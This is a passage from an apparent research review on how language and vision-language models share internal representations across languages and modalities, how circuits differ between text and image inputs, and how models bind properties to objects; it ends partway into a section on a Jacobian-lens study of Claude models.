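In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this separation more directly. They gave Llama-2 one prompt that asked it to translate "book" from German into Italian and another that asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied any layer up to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about 16, it wrote "lemon" in Italian. After that, it wrote "book" in Italian. So the output language entered the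 state before the concept did, and for a few layers the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

This result doesn't show that the concept is language-neutral, because the model might represent a German "book" and a French "book" differently and learn a separate route between every pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging the states for the same word across several source languages and inserting the average into a new translation prompt. If each state is a concept part plus a language part, the average should keep the concept and blur the language, but if the two are inseparable, it should be a mixture that the model can't use. The averaged states improved translation, and the model could also write a definition from one. A likely reason is that an ambiguous word in one language often has an unambiguous translation in another, so averaging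 removes the unwanted meanings. The general pattern also held in six other models, including Aya-23.

The evidence fits language-neutral concepts biased towards English better than internal translation into English. But "neutral" may be too strong, since Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors for the same concept differed partly by language.

### Features shared between languages

While the studies above treat a state as a single vector, others break the computation into smaller parts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret than the model's own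 neurons. For example, a feature might respond to the idea of smallness. The researchers then traced which features influenced each other and the output.

Researchers gave a language model the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and other features tracked the language and selected the right word for "large". The researchers classed parts of the circuit as multilingual, and 20 of the 27 features in those parts were active in all three languages. Their influence varied by language, though, and only 10 of them were influential enough to remain in all three simplified diagrams.

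Swapping features gave stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. They could also change the language and keep the rest of the computation. In the synonym experiment, however, the answer changed only when they added the features at about four times their normal strength, and they used six times for the main result.

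To measure how common features shared across languages are, Anthropic researchers collected paragraphs on many topics, along with translations, and divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was higher for translations than for unrelated paragraphs, mainly in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for language pairs that don't share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic's summary for general readers says that shared circuitry increases with scale, but two models are limited evidence for a general trend.

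However, the multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, which relied more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation. They also warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes.

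Since Claude's training data is not public, that study can't show how much the sharing depends on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models instead. They used five languages (English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese) and varied the share of English from 20% to 90%. For each feature f, they calculated

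H(f) = −Σ p(l) log p(l),

where p(l) is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language l. After rescaling, H is 0 for a feature that is active in one language only and 1 for a feature that is equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, whatever the mixture of training languages. This held even in a model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. This is the clearest evidence that English is not needed for shared middle layers. The mixture still had some effect. The overlap between English features and those of other languages grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased.

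Harrasse and colleagues call the sharing a fundamental architectural property. This claim goes beyond their results, because they did not compare transformers with other architectures. The pattern was also missing from their four-layer models, where all layers had similar scores. They take this as a sign that a model needs some minimum size to show the pattern, but the four-layer models had also learned from translated children's stories instead of web text.

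A model with shared middle layers can still perform worse in some languages than in others. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it was built on equal amounts of all five languages, and the first few layers had to reassemble them. Harrasse and colleagues also found weak late-layer features in the languages where the models did worse. Both problems arise before or after the shared middle layers.

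### Why training would produce sharing

As in connector training, no term in a language model's loss directly rewards similar states. Wu and colleagues suggest that sharing makes efficient use of a model's capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs a million facts in each of five languages. Storing them separately takes five million associations. Storing them once takes one million, plus one association from each word to its concept and another back. With 50,000 words per language, that adds 500,000 associations, for a total of 1.5 million.

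A second reason doesn't depend on any shortage of space. Different data types describe many of the same things, and gradient descent can carry what it learns from one to another if their states are similar. Consider a single weight matrix W in a middle layer, whose output is Wh for a state h. If an English example gives an error signal δ at that output, a training step of size η changes W by −ηδhᵀ. The effect of this change on a French state h′ is

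ΔW h′ = −η(h·h′)δ.

The French output receives almost the whole correction if the two states are nearly identical, and none of it if they are at right angles. So every English sentence about the capital of Canada improves the French answer to the extent that the states overlap. Training adjusts the earlier layers too, and once W works for h, moving h′ closer to h is an easy way to reduce the error on French text. Where two languages need different outputs, the same transfer increases the error, which would favour separation in the last layers. Real networks have many such matrices with nonlinear functions between them, so this is a reason to expect sharing, not proof that it must occur.

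The available evidence favours common structure over lack of room as the reason models share representations. If models shared only because they lacked room, larger models should share less, but Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than the smaller model. BLOOM, which Wu and colleagues consider arguably the weakest of their models, did worst on the formal descriptions of sentences, and the four-layer models had no distinct shared middle. On the other side, Schut and colleagues found that smaller models passed through English more often, and they suggest a more limited representation space as the reason. But passing through English is not the same as sharing, and Mixtral-8x22B counts as smaller than Llama-3.1-70B only by the number of parameters it uses for each token.

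Some evidence also suggests the transfer that the gradient argument predicts. Harrasse and colleagues trained models on data that was 90% English and only 2.5% each of the other languages, yet the models still predicted languages such as Arabic competitively. A comparison with a model trained on the same amount of Arabic alone would show how much of this performance came from the other languages. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need to vary a model's size while keeping its training data fixed. None of these comparisons between models of different sizes does this cleanly.

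## When the meaning is shared but the processing is not

A shared middle space makes it easier for a model to treat equivalent inputs alike, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Vision-language models, for example, usually answer a question better when its content comes as text than when it comes as an image, and much of the processing for the two formats happens in different parts of the network.

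### Five tasks in two versions

*Same Task, Different Circuits* compares three models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) on five tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the counting task, the model receives seven objects as a list of words or as a picture and counts those of one kind. In the arithmetic task, it receives a calculation such as "56 + 14" as text or as an image of black characters on a white background. In the other three tasks, it has to give the colour of an object at a given position in a row, a fact about a person or landmark, or the mood of a scene.

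Models did better with text than with images in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Qwen got 99.2% of the arithmetic right with text and 67.6% with images. Both exceptions came from Pixtral, which did better with images at counting and naming colours.

The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each version, meaning a set of components that is enough to do the task. A component here is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular position in the input. To score a component, they asked how much the answer would change if its activation came from another prompt with a different answer. Running the model once for every component would take too long, so they estimated the effect as

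|(a′ − a) · g|,

where a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ is the activation on the other prompt, and g says how steeply the right answer's lead over the other answer changes with the activation. They averaged g over five steps between the two prompts.

Next, they kept only the highest-scoring components and gave all the others their activations from the other prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives,

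F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none),

where D is the right answer's lead with the circuit, nothing or the full model left intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead is 5 in the full model, −5 with every component replaced, and 3 with only the circuit intact. Then F is 8/10, or 0.8. The researchers used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8, which on average contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

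To measure overlap, they divided the number of components that appear in both circuits by the number that appear in at least one, then rescaled the result so that random circuits of the same size would score 0 and identical circuits 1. On average, the two versions of a task shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the positions that hold the picture or the list, 12% at the positions of the question, and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The 12% is the most surprising figure, because the question is worded almost identically in both versions.

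### Swapping parts of the circuits

Different components can still do the same job. To test this, the researchers replaced the question part of the text circuit with the question part of the image circuit and measured faithfulness on text prompts. They also did the reverse and repeated the test for the other parts. Swapping the question parts or the answer parts made little difference. Swapping the data parts, which process the picture or the list, was no better than inserting random components.

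So the model uses different components to process the question in the two versions, but either set works for both. The important difference arises earlier, when the model extracts the content from the picture or the list. The low overlap between components, taken alone, would have suggested that the model processes the two versions much more differently than it does.

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, ran the same tests on written and spoken sentences in two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. Again, the question and answer parts were interchangeable and the data parts were not. The overlap was much higher than for images, at 0.54 to 0.68 for the question and 0.66 to 0.89 for the answer, possibly because a recording, unlike a picture, contains the same words in the same order as the text. In Ultravox, even the data parts had an overlap above 0.40, but swapping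 them failed. So neither high nor low overlap reliably shows whether two parts are interchangeable.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that the model has no unified number space, based on attention heads alone. In 73.58% of cases, it found no overlap between the heads that matter for counting objects in images and those that matter for counting in text. But as the swap results show, separate components may still perform the same function, so the lack of overlap can't establish that conclusion.

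*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports a large overlap between the neurons active in vision-language models and in related text-only models during inference tasks. This does not by itself show that one model processes different kinds of input in the same way, because the paper compares two models and a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

### Different circuits for the same task in text

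Circuits can differ even between inputs of the same modality. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four text tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task.

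Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. Some differences in faithfulness were large. In a task about which object is in which box, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But when the task was to continue a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

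The circuit pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with about 0.55 for the other pairs. These figures count connections between components, so they can't be compared directly with the 12% and 38% for images and text. But they show that 100% is the wrong baseline. To find out how much of the difference is due to modality, researchers would need to compare text with images and text with reworded text using the same method.

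Rai and colleagues also found that high faithfulness doesn't guarantee a single mechanism. They mixed arithmetic with the questions about boxes and looked for one circuit. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Most of the mixed circuit's connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. The factual task in *Same Task, Different Circuits* combines questions about athletes, musicians and landmarks, so its circuit for facts could be several mechanisms joined together.

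### Back-patching and the timing of image processing

The models do worse with images than with text, even though they can process the question and produce the answer in much the same way for both. *Same Task, Different Circuits* proposes that this happens because the states of an image become similar to those of the equivalent text too late. The researchers compared each image position with all the text positions in the matching prompt at the same layer, took the highest cosine similarity, and averaged the results. The similarity increased with depth, but by the time it was high, the model had already moved information from the image to later positions.

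They tested this idea with back-patching, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They ran the model on an image question, saved the states at the image positions in a late layer, then ran it again with those states inserted into an earlier layer. For counting in Gemma, the best result came from moving states from around layer 36 to around layer 5.

Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gain was 0.3 points for facts in Qwen but 17.8 points for the mood of a scene in Pixtral. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of image understanding, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. Repeating the procedure on the same input usually reduced accuracy, perhaps because the states then differed too much from what the early layers normally receive.

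These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best pair for each model and task. Back-patching also gives the image extra processing, which might help for reasons unrelated to text. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. This is good evidence against a general benefit from extra processing, but images might need more of it than text for some other reason.

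The LatentLens results add to this doubt, because comparing image and text representations only within the same layer can miss matches between early-layer image representations and later-layer text representations. Back-patching therefore shows that the timing of image processing affects accuracy, but not that similarity to text is the cause.

Cho and colleagues used back-patching on a different problem, in which a recording and a text contradicted each other, for example about whether stations were open. The models tended to follow the text. Back-patching the audio states raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 35% to 46%. Removing the text circuit had a larger effect, raising that share from 33% to 82% for one type of contradiction in Qwen2-Audio. The information from the recording was evidently still available even when it had little influence on the answer.

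### The same question as text and as an image

Circuit analysis requires access to a model's internal states, but anyone who can query a model can compare its answers to equivalent inputs. If the answers differ, the processing must differ somewhere. Matching answers are weaker evidence of shared processing, because separate mechanisms can produce the same correct answer.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same questions presented as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. It counted only questions that the model could transcribe perfectly from the image. The share of these questions that a model answered the same way in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini.

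This share partly reflects ability. If a model is right 95% of the time in each form, its three answers must match on at least 85% of questions, even if its errors never coincide. Three random guesses from four options match 6.25% of the time, so DeepSeek's score may be little better than guessing, though the comparison is rough because some questions were open-ended. Van Sprang and colleagues therefore also looked at questions that a model answered correctly in at least one form. GPT-5-mini failed in another form on 8.7% of these, and Phi-4 on 82.3%.

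Van Sprang and colleagues found that, among the models whose internal states they could examine, those with more similar states for images and matching words also gave more consistent answers. However, better models may simply score higher on both. The researchers suggest increasing the similarity directly to see whether consistency improves.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures in academic multiple-choice questions. All 42 models tested became less accurate, by 19.6 points on average. The loss averaged 10.1 points for models trained to reason at length and 25.5 for the others. Ten times more training compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller.

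*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses images that show the text of the question. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) also uses images of text, including graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test. The newer models in these studies still lose accuracy, but by very different amounts.

| Study | Change to the input | Model | Accuracy lost (points) |
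|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Pictures replace some words | Gemini-3-Flash | 4.2 |
| Hua and colleagues | Pictures replace some words | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Hua and colleagues | Pictures replace some words | GPT-5.1 | 7.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Question becomes an image of text | Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 1.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Question becomes an image of text | GPT-5.2 | 11.7 |
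| Lau and colleagues | Science question becomes an image of text | Gemini-3.6-Flash | 4.2 |
| Lau and colleagues | Science question becomes an image of text | Qwen3.6-27B | 8.3 |
| Lau and colleagues | Science question becomes an image of text | Gemma4-31B | 10.1 |

The gap also depends on the kind of image. *SEAM* (2025) uses standard notations from chess, chemistry, music and graph theory, such as a musical score and the same music written in letters. Across the eight models that Hua and colleagues could compare on both benchmarks, those that were more accurate on one tended to be more accurate on the other, but the sizes of their gaps were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A model doesn't seem to have one general "modality gap" that would appear on any benchmark.

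Part of the loss in TokenSwap may come from unclear pictures. Two people identified the intended concept among four options 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. Questions contained 4.58 pictures on average, so if errors were independent and accuracy was about 90% per picture, nearly four questions in ten would contain a picture that a person might misread out of context. However, Hua and colleagues kept only questions that a model could still answer when captions replaced the pictures. The loss was much smaller when they used pictures of the written words instead, so most of the original loss came from difficulty recognising the objects.

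Recognition explains less of the gap for images of text. Lau and colleagues asked models to transcribe maths problems from images, then gave them their own transcriptions as ordinary text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 50.9% of the problems when given the original text, 39.9% when given images and 52.9% when given its own transcriptions. The model could read the problems and solve them as text, but did worse when it worked directly from the images.

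Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to problems shown as images came after a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and would have failed many of them as text too.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the gap. Models write much shorter answers when given images and often skip the step-by-step working. Training them on worked solutions from text paired with images of the same problems narrowed the gap substantially. But Lau and colleagues say their checks rule out answer length as the explanation, and van Sprang and colleagues found inconsistencies even though they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Shorter working probably accounts for some of the gap in some models.

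The studies' results also differ on whether transcription helps. When van Sprang and colleagues told models to transcribe the image before solving the problem, accuracy on systems of equations rose by 10.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B but fell by 5.3 in Gemma-3-12B. One possible reason is that Lau and colleagues supplied the transcription as a new text input, whereas these models had to transcribe and solve the problem in one go.

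### The same fact in different languages

A similar problem arises between languages, even with no vision encoder involved. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tests recall of the same facts, such as the capital of France, in 17 languages and compares all 136 pairs of languages using the Jaccard index, the same ratio as the circuit overlap before rescaling. Suppose a model recalls 80 facts in English and 60 in French, including 50 that it recalls in both. Its correct answers cover 90 distinct facts, so the index is 50/90, or 56%.

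*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures what share of them it also judges correctly in another language. In the invented example, the equivalent figure is 50/80, or 62.5%. Counting matching answers instead would be misleading, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in both languages would look consistent. The study also uses linear probes to check whether the information is present before the model answers. If a probe succeeds where the answer is wrong, the model has the information but doesn't use it properly, much as with the transcribed maths problems.

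Answers can also differ between languages by chance, so *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) samples 10 answers to each question at each of two randomness settings and compares how often each answer appears in each language. It finds that factual answers are systematically unstable across languages in Gemma 3, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. *PolyFact* (2026) tests models on identical facts in twelve languages to separate whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can use that fact in each language. If a model can recall a fact in English but not in Japanese, it has stored the fact, so the failure must lie in how it retrieves the fact from the Japanese question or how it expresses the answer.

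A question about a capital city should have the same answer in every language. It is less clear that a medical question should, and *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) finds that researchers assume this without proving it. Some benchmarks, for example, treat Spanish physicians' answers as correct in every language without consulting physicians elsewhere. A model that answers differently in another language could be making a mistake or reflecting a real difference in medical practice.

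## How a model keeps track of which property belongs to which object

A picture of a red square and a blue circle matches the phrase "a red square and a blue circle" but not "a blue square and a red circle", although both phrases mention the same colours and shapes. To tell the phrases apart, a model has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Cognitive scientists call this binding.

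The difficulty is easiest to see in a model that has one vector for each feature and represents a scene by adding them up. If r, b, s and c are the vectors for red, blue, square and circle, then

(r + s) + (b + c) = (b + s) + (r + c).

The two scenes give the same vector, so no later layer can distinguish them. The model could instead use a conjunctive code, which has a separate, unrelated vector for every combination, such as "red square". With six colours and six shapes, this code needs 36 vectors instead of 12, and what the model learns about red squares doesn't help it with red circles.

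A transformer has an advantage over this simple model because it keeps a separate state for each token or image patch. But it still has to connect those states, because the words "square" and "red" occupy different positions in "the square is red and the circle is blue", and an object in a picture can cover several patches.

### Tags that link a name to its property

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. Their prompts placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, for example, then asked which city Bob lived in. They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, or binding ID, and adds it to the states of both the name and the country:

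state of name k = f(name) + b(k),
state of country k = g(country) + d(k).

Here b(k) and d(k) are the two halves of the tag for pair k. "Bob" and "Thailand" both carry the tag for the second pair. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

Tags help a transformer because the tagged states stay at separate positions, where attention can compare them. They would not help the simple model above if it added everything into one vector, because the total would contain the same tags however the properties were paired.

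To test the idea, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags without changing the countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%. This is the most convincing result, because if each swap had simply damaged the model's states, doing both would not have restored accuracy. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

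The tags also work across tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for that task's own tags and 33% for guessing. The interventions worked better in larger models. However, the model used a different mechanism in one question-answering task, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

These tags don't depend on exact token positions. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the positional information so that the two names traded places, the model's answers hardly changed. The tag may instead encode the order in which the pairs were mentioned. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a direction in models' internal states that encodes this order, and moving the states along it made the models give an entity a different attribute.

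### Three ways to look up an answer

Tracking pairs by order of mention works well for two or three pairs but less well for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models (2 to 72 billion parameters) on lists of up to 20 groups. They found that models combine three kinds of lookup, and designed pairs of prompts to separate them.

In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If the copied state had no effect, the answer would still be "tea". Each kind of lookup predicts a different answer.

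| Lookup | What the copied state carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

The model needs the reflexive lookup because attention can only reach earlier tokens. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to return "Tim". It computed the state for "Tim" before it reached "tea", so that state contains nothing about tea to match. But the state for "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim".

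A copied pointer is hard to distinguish from a copied answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer to the second prompt to a word that was not in the first, such as "cod". The model did not give this word when they copied the state from the usual layer, but it did when they used the next layer. The earlier state must therefore have held a pointer that had no target in the first prompt.

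In lists of 20 groups, the positional lookup controlled the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The lexical and reflexive lookups contributed more there, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the indicated position. The positional signal in the middle also weakened as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. These figures describe what happens when the three lookups conflict, not how often a model answers an ordinary question correctly. In an ordinary prompt, all three lookups point to the same answer, and when the researchers made two of them agree, the model consistently gave that answer.

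To combine the lookups in one formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the candidate in group i the score

Y(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r],

where p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive lookups indicate. N is a bell curve around p, which is wider in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The fitted weights w₂ and w₃ vary with the group.

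On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the probabilities that a small Gemma model gave. Predicting only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. That low score understates the importance of position, because the bell curve on its own scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Much of the failure comes from assuming that the model represents the position exactly.

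### Places as tags in images

In pictures, the place of an object can do the job that order does in text. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them. The model had to describe the missing shape, which it did in three stages:

1. In roughly layers 5 to 15, the states of the caption's words pick up the places of the objects they describe.
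2. In layers 18 to 21, attention heads at the last token work out the place of the object that the caption has not mentioned.
3. In layers 21 to 27, other heads use that place to find the right patches and retrieve the object's colour and shape.

In the first stage, the model's representation of the words "red square" comes to include the location of a red square in the picture, so text and images share information about position.

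To test the third stage, Assouel and colleagues showed the model four objects and asked for the colour of one. Attention finds relevant positions by comparing a query with a vector, called a key, at each position. They swapped the part of two objects' keys that encodes location. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model give the other object's colour, with an effectiveness of 93% to 99%. The same swap in earlier layers had much less effect.

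The tags become less reliable when objects share features. With nine objects, the model described the missing one correctly 99% of the time if every object had its own colour and shape. Accuracy fell to 89% if the objects were the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. With 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the features were more varied and 59% when there were only four colours and four shapes.

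Assouel and colleagues then replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with its average state from the more varied images that had the target in the same place. This raised accuracy from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with 16, recovering about half of the lost accuracy in each case. The replacement supplied the correct place, so a poor representation of place seems to cause a large share of these errors, but not all. Assouel and colleagues tested only one model and don't know why sharing features weakens the tags.

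### Why shared features cause errors

People who see a scene only briefly sometimes combine features from different objects, such as reporting a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) looked for similar errors in four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

The models found a green circle among red circles perfectly, even with 50 distractors. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and much lower with more. The circle can be identified by colour alone, but the L can only be identified by its combination of colour and shape. The models also counted accurately up to about five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six. They counted worst when all the objects were identical and best when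 they all differed in colour and shape, so the number of objects alone can't explain the errors.

Features shared with other objects could draw a model's attention away from the object it is looking for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is a red square and each matching feature adds 2 to an object's attention score. The target scores 4, a red circle scores 2 and a blue circle scores 0. After the softmax, the target receives 73% of the attention if there are 20 blue circles, but only 27% if there are 20 red circles. In a conjunctive code, which represents each combination of features separately, the red circles would match no better than the blue ones.

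Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found evidence for both parts of this explanation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Objects that shared one feature had internal states of intermediate similarity, as expected if the model reuses its features. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the one expected from reusable features and at 0.63 with the one expected from a conjunctive code. During visual search, attention to distractors went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target.

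Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, asked whether similarity between objects' representations predicts errors. They worked with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To get a vector for "red", they averaged the states of red shapes in many places and subtracted the average over all shapes. They checked these vectors by changing a state h to

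h′ = h − (h·v)v + (h·v)w,

where v and w are the vectors for the original and new colours, both of length 1. This takes out whatever the state has of the old colour and puts in the same amount of the new one. The models then reported the new colour of an object in a photograph 85% to 96% of the time, although the vectors came from simple drawings. Vectors from ordinary trained probes succeeded only 3.7% of the time in two of the three models, so a direction that is good for detecting a colour can be nearly useless for changing it.

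For visual search, the researchers made vectors for all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes from single-object images. They then showed the models 2 to 40 shapes and compared the target's vector with that of the most similar distractor. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, both when the target was present (correlations from −0.90 to −0.97) and when it was absent (−0.69 to −0.88).

These correlations are probably stronger than the relationship in individual trials, because the researchers grouped trials by similarity before calculating them. A larger crowd is also more likely to contain a similar distractor, so part of the effect may come from crowding.

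The overlap that causes these errors also helps the model generalise. If red squares and red circles share a component for red, the model can apply what it learns about one to the other, as in the gradient argument for shared middle layers. But it can also confuse them when both are present. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) uses this trade-off to explain why human working memory holds so little. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) develops a mathematical theory of the trade-off for systems with limited resolution, and demonstrates it in an image network trained on birds, where identifying species competed with generalising to related ones.

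### Processing objects one at a time

People can avoid many binding errors by attending to one object at a time. Savietto and colleagues argue that vision-language models can't do this because they process the whole scene in a single pass. This claim seems too strong, since a model that writes its answer token by token can attend to the image again at every step.

The developers of Molmo trained it to write each object's coordinates before giving a count. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo-7B's attention moved from object to object as the model wrote, although the training never specified where attention should go. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, the model continued from the later one and skipped the objects in between.

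They also trained Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5 to point in this way, and report that the training eliminated binding errors in their tasks and helped the models handle cases unlike their training examples. If so, a model can use reusable features and still avoid such errors. These features cause problems mainly when the model handles many similar objects at once.

Even fairly small models now do well on sparse scenes. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, for example, answered 89% to 99% of Song and colleagues' questions about three objects that had no colours or shapes in common. In the 2026 experiments by Savietto and colleagues and Haputhanthri and colleagues, open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters still made errors on crowded scenes with shared features. The commercial models tested in 2024 all have successors now. It is therefore unclear how far the largest current models have overcome the failures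 in search and counting.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes binding as a continuing weakness of modern models, but the evidence it cites comes from studies published between 2023 and 2025. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) also argues that simple visual failures persist in very capable models, and conjectures that scale alone won't remove them. It attributes these failures to a mismatch between the representations of the vision and language components. A combined model could fail to recognise a concept that both components had already learned if the data used to train them together didn't include it. Models with better-matched representations failed less often.

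This may explain why models have trouble with unusual objects, but it is less convincing for coloured shapes. Their features are all familiar, yet the same red square becomes harder to identify when red circles and blue squares surround it.

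## A common internal format for reasoning and report

Each lookup that binds a property to an object fetches one item for one question. A model that answers in several steps also has to pass intermediate results between parts of its computation, which would be easier if many parts could read the same format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a format in Anthropic's Claude models. The study began with the words a model is disposed to say and found that the directions associated with these words also carry concepts the model uses without saying them.

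### The Jacobian lens

A change to a state h at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final states at that position and later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect is close to linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit change in coordinate j of h.

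A single Jacobian applies to one pair of positions in one text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 samples of text like that used in training, each 128 tokens long:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t.

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and treat the result as the final state:

p = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h)),

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before it. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It ranks tokens by how strongly the state tends to favour them, either immediately or later in the text. Each row of W J(ℓ) is the J-lens direction for one token.

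Averaging over contexts separates a general tendency to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. As an invented example, suppose that adding a vector to the state raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten contexts. In one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 5. From that context alone, the vector would seem to represent "eight", but the average rise over all ten is 1 for "spider" and only 0.5 for "eight".

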